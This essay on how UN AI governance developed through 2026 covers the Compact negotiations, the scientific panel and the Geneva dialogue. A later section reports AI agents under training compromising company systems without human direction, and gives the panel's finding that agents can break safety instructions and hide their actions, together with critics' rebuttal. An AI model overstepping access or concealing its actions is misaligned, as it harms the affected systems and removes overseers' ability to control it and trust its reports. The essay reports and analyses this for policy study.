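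*The UN’s New AI Panel*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, has since criticised the UN's scientific panel for lacking urgency about AGI and endorsed a separate expert group's recommendations, which included creating a dedicated agency. Guterres told the panel in March 2026 that it was "in a race against time" (UN News, *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’*, 2026).

### Three possible thresholds

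The members listed three developments that could justify starting work on a stronger institution:

- Someone might be about to develop AI systems that nobody could control or contain.
- Someone might deploy systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state.
- AI systems might show signs of "superintelligence", roughly an ability far beyond that of people in most fields. The members said that no system of the time had this.

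These conditions are hard to apply. Some people would have said in 2024 that the first was already met, and the members themselves wrote that no one understood AI well enough to fully control its outputs. The second describes something that has already gone wrong, so it gives little warning. The members offered no test for the third, and experts would almost certainly disagree about the signs. The compute limit in the MAGIC proposal had its own faults, but it was at least a number that states could check.

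The members also did not make anyone responsible for declaring that AI had crossed a threshold. The panel could publish evidence and governments could discuss it, but the Member States would decide whether to begin a formal process, including those with the most to lose from limits on their own companies.

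## What governments accepted and what exists now (2024 to December 2026)

Member States were negotiating the Global Digital Compact while the Advisory Body wrote its final report. Before the report came out, they had cut back several proposals that also appear in it. They adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the report's release.

### How the Compact's AI clauses shrank

In the first draft, dated 1 April 2024, negotiators asked the scientific panel to report every six months, give early warning where necessary, and support common definitions and methods for assessing AI. The South Centre (2024), a think tank set up by developing countries, called the early-warning role timely. Negotiators removed that role in May, along with the six-month schedule. In June they asked for annual reports but dropped the common methods, and in July they removed the annual schedule.

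The early-warning role was a real loss, because the Advisory Body's plan to wait and watch depended on somebody giving a warning in time.

The dialogue changed with every draft. In April it was an annual meeting of experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes. In May negotiators replaced it with an International Contact Group, an annual meeting of each government's AI safety officials. In the 26 June draft they returned to a dialogue, this time among Member States. By July they had opened it to everyone with a stake in AI and dropped the commitment to hold it every year.

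The contact group, which was dropped after one draft, looks like the most useful version for states that might later want to cooperate more. Safety officials who met regularly could have started comparing tests or set up peer review like the Financial Action Task Force's.

Negotiators cut the fund the most. In April, they wanted it to support compute for applying existing models to local data, so even the most generous version was not meant for training frontier models. In June, they removed the initial $100 million. By 11 July, the date of the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), they had removed the fund as well and only invited Guterres to develop "innovative financing options". They put this draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless a state objected before a deadline.

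They treated the proposed UN office similarly. In June they committed to setting up a "lean office" for digital technology, but in July they only asked Guterres to submit a proposal for one. They described the UN's role in governing AI as "central" in April and "important" in July. The United States had been calling new panels and funds premature that summer, but the drafts do not show who asked for which cut.

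In paragraph 56 of the adopted text, which the ITU reproduces, Member States committed to establishing a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" within the UN, which would make "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". They also committed to starting a "Global Dialogue on AI Governance" within the UN, to be held alongside existing UN meetings. They left the size of the panel and the frequency of the dialogue to later negotiations.

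The wording on funding was slightly stronger again than in July. Member States now asked Guterres for financing options that took account of the Advisory Body's recommendation for a fund, but they added the word "voluntary", so no state had to contribute.

The only form of joint development in these clauses is shared access. Member States encouraged partnerships that would "facilitate artificial intelligence model training and development" and widen access to open models, data and compute. They promised to use existing UN bodies to build computing capacity in developing countries. They did not mention a shared laboratory or an agency.

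### Resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how the panel and dialogue would work. The talks began in January 2025 and produced a first draft and four revisions by mid-July, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Member States adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

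The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Guterres runs an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appoints them. His recommendations take account of expertise, region, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest and keep their disclosures up to date.

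The members summarise existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. This restores a little of the lost early-warning role, because they can warn of a problem without waiting for the annual report.

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. Its two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, so governments do not have to agree on a text.

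Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Negotiators spelled out this limit in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The limit excludes states' use of AI in armed conflict, one of the main worries in the 2024 expert survey, and makes the panel a poor substitute for an agency that would monitor threats to international peace.

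The General Assembly gave neither body a new budget. Guterres has to support them from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are made public.

Negotiators also weakened the planned outcome of the talks. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the talks would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance under the June draft, and to a negotiated declaration under the July draft. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings". These will contribute to a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when Member States may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

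### The vote on the members

The United States let the AI resolution pass in August 2025, though it could presumably have called for a vote and opposed it. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

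The United States took a harder line on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly considered Guterres's list of 40 names. The US delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 Member States did not vote. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

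Guterres called the appointment of the 40-member scientific panel "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Among the panel's supporters, China asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, the European Union stressed scientific independence, and the United Kingdom urged it to publish its working procedures.

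The panel went ahead despite the American objection, and two of its members are from the United States. The objection would be a far greater obstacle to an inspection agency or a pooled laboratory, which would need American cooperation.

### The first reports and the Geneva dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented a preliminary report on 1 July.

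The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Le Poidevin. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted by Rudaw. (An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, rather than only answering questions.) The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines whose effectiveness had rarely been tested, and noted that developers still run many of the safety assessments of their own systems, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

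The panel also described a dilemma in which governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. The Advisory Body had written much the same in 2024 and still recommended waiting. This time, however, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," according to UN News (2026).

Some critics doubted the panel's independence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published three weeks before the preliminary report, Tony Oweke pointed out that four of the 40 members worked mainly for large US technology companies. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He wrote that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. He also contrasted its annual reports with those of the IPCC, which take six to seven years but go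 through extensive review. His concern about quality is fair, but a report on AI that took six years would be out of date when it appeared.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts, but it does not forbid them or require anyone to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy improvement. The panel has responded to doubts about its independence mainly by describing its independence from the UN. Its press release that month stressed that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval.

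The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with about 1,500 delegates. With that many people and only two days, it was bound to be more like a conference than a negotiation. The next one is due in New York in May 2027.

### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What the Compact agreed in 2024 | What had come of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A panel, with no fixed size or schedule | 40 members, one preliminary report and one thematic brief |
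| Policy dialogue, twice a year | A dialogue, with no fixed frequency | Annual meetings of up to two days, the first in July 2026 |
| AI standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together | No exchange in resolution 79/325 |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships and the use of existing UN bodies | No network in resolution 79/325, which leaves the work to existing UN agencies |
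| Global fund | A request for voluntary financing options | Guterres's 2025 options paper, suggesting an initial $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Global AI data framework | A request for a UN working group on data governance in general | A progress report due from the group by September 2027 |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a digital office | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

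Governments created the two bodies that produce reports and discussion, but in weaker forms than the Advisory Body had proposed. Member States did not establish the fund or the capacity network in either the Compact or the 2025 resolution. Those two proposals came closest to joint development, and they needed money and hardware.

The digital office covers a broader subject than the Advisory Body wanted, but it has still gained a role in AI. Oweke wrote that governments had been unwilling to let the office run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat under Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO.

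### The September brief and the first threshold

The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised parts of both companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

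The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It also found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not take this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. In keeping with its mandate, the panel made no recommendations and instead described methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might adapt.

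The incident does not clearly meet the Advisory Body's first threshold, which concerned AI systems that nobody could control or contain, because people did stop these agents. But the threshold also covers systems that someone may be about to build, and the panel says roughly that nobody can be sure about those. The panel's definition of lost control is also easier to meet than the Advisory Body's, because it covers any situation in which humans cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. For part of the summer, OpenAI does not seem to have been reliably constraining its agents.

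A government that wanted to start work on an agency could reasonably cite the brief, but a reluctant government could reply that the panel had predicted nothing. Resolution 79/325 does not settle who is right, because it does not tie any government decision to the panel's findings. Member States also left research on an agency out of the panel's tasks, although the Advisory Body had suggested it, and the ban on prescriptive reports would make it awkward for the panel to take up.

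The brief answers one worry about the plan to wait and watch, at least in this case. The panel published it about two months after the breach ended, drawing on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A company involved in a future breach could still decide to share less.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body. They argued that the agents, given a fixed goal and weakly enforced rules, did what their developers had built them to do. In their view, the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and read human motives into text that a model had merely generated. They wanted more attention to legal liability, which the panel had discussed but considered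 difficult to apply to advanced AI.

The panel had partly anticipated them by naming poor cybersecurity first and noting that it used words like "goal" as shorthand for behaviour. Both explanations could easily be true, but they call for different remedies. If the main cause was carelessness at one company, national courts and regulators could deal with most of it. If ordinary training methods tend to produce agents like these, every developer has the same unsolved problem, and the case for pooled safety research of the kind Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023 is much stronger.

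### Whether states want more than they did

Some leaders have since gone further in public than most did in 2024. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

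President Trump's statements that month are harder to interpret. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if he would accept a few limits that also bind China but would refuse an international regulator. Accepting such limits would still go further than the United States did in February, when it objected even to a panel that writes reports.

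Interest in shared rules has probably grown, but mostly outside the UN. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a deal there could cover most frontier developers, but it would leave out most of the countries the Advisory Body wanted to include.

There is much less sign that governments want to build AI together. The call for a dedicated agency that Fair Observer endorsed came from a group of experts, not from governments. The Manchester Compact's four subjects do not include pooled research, and under independent checks, the companies that now develop frontier models would continue to do so.
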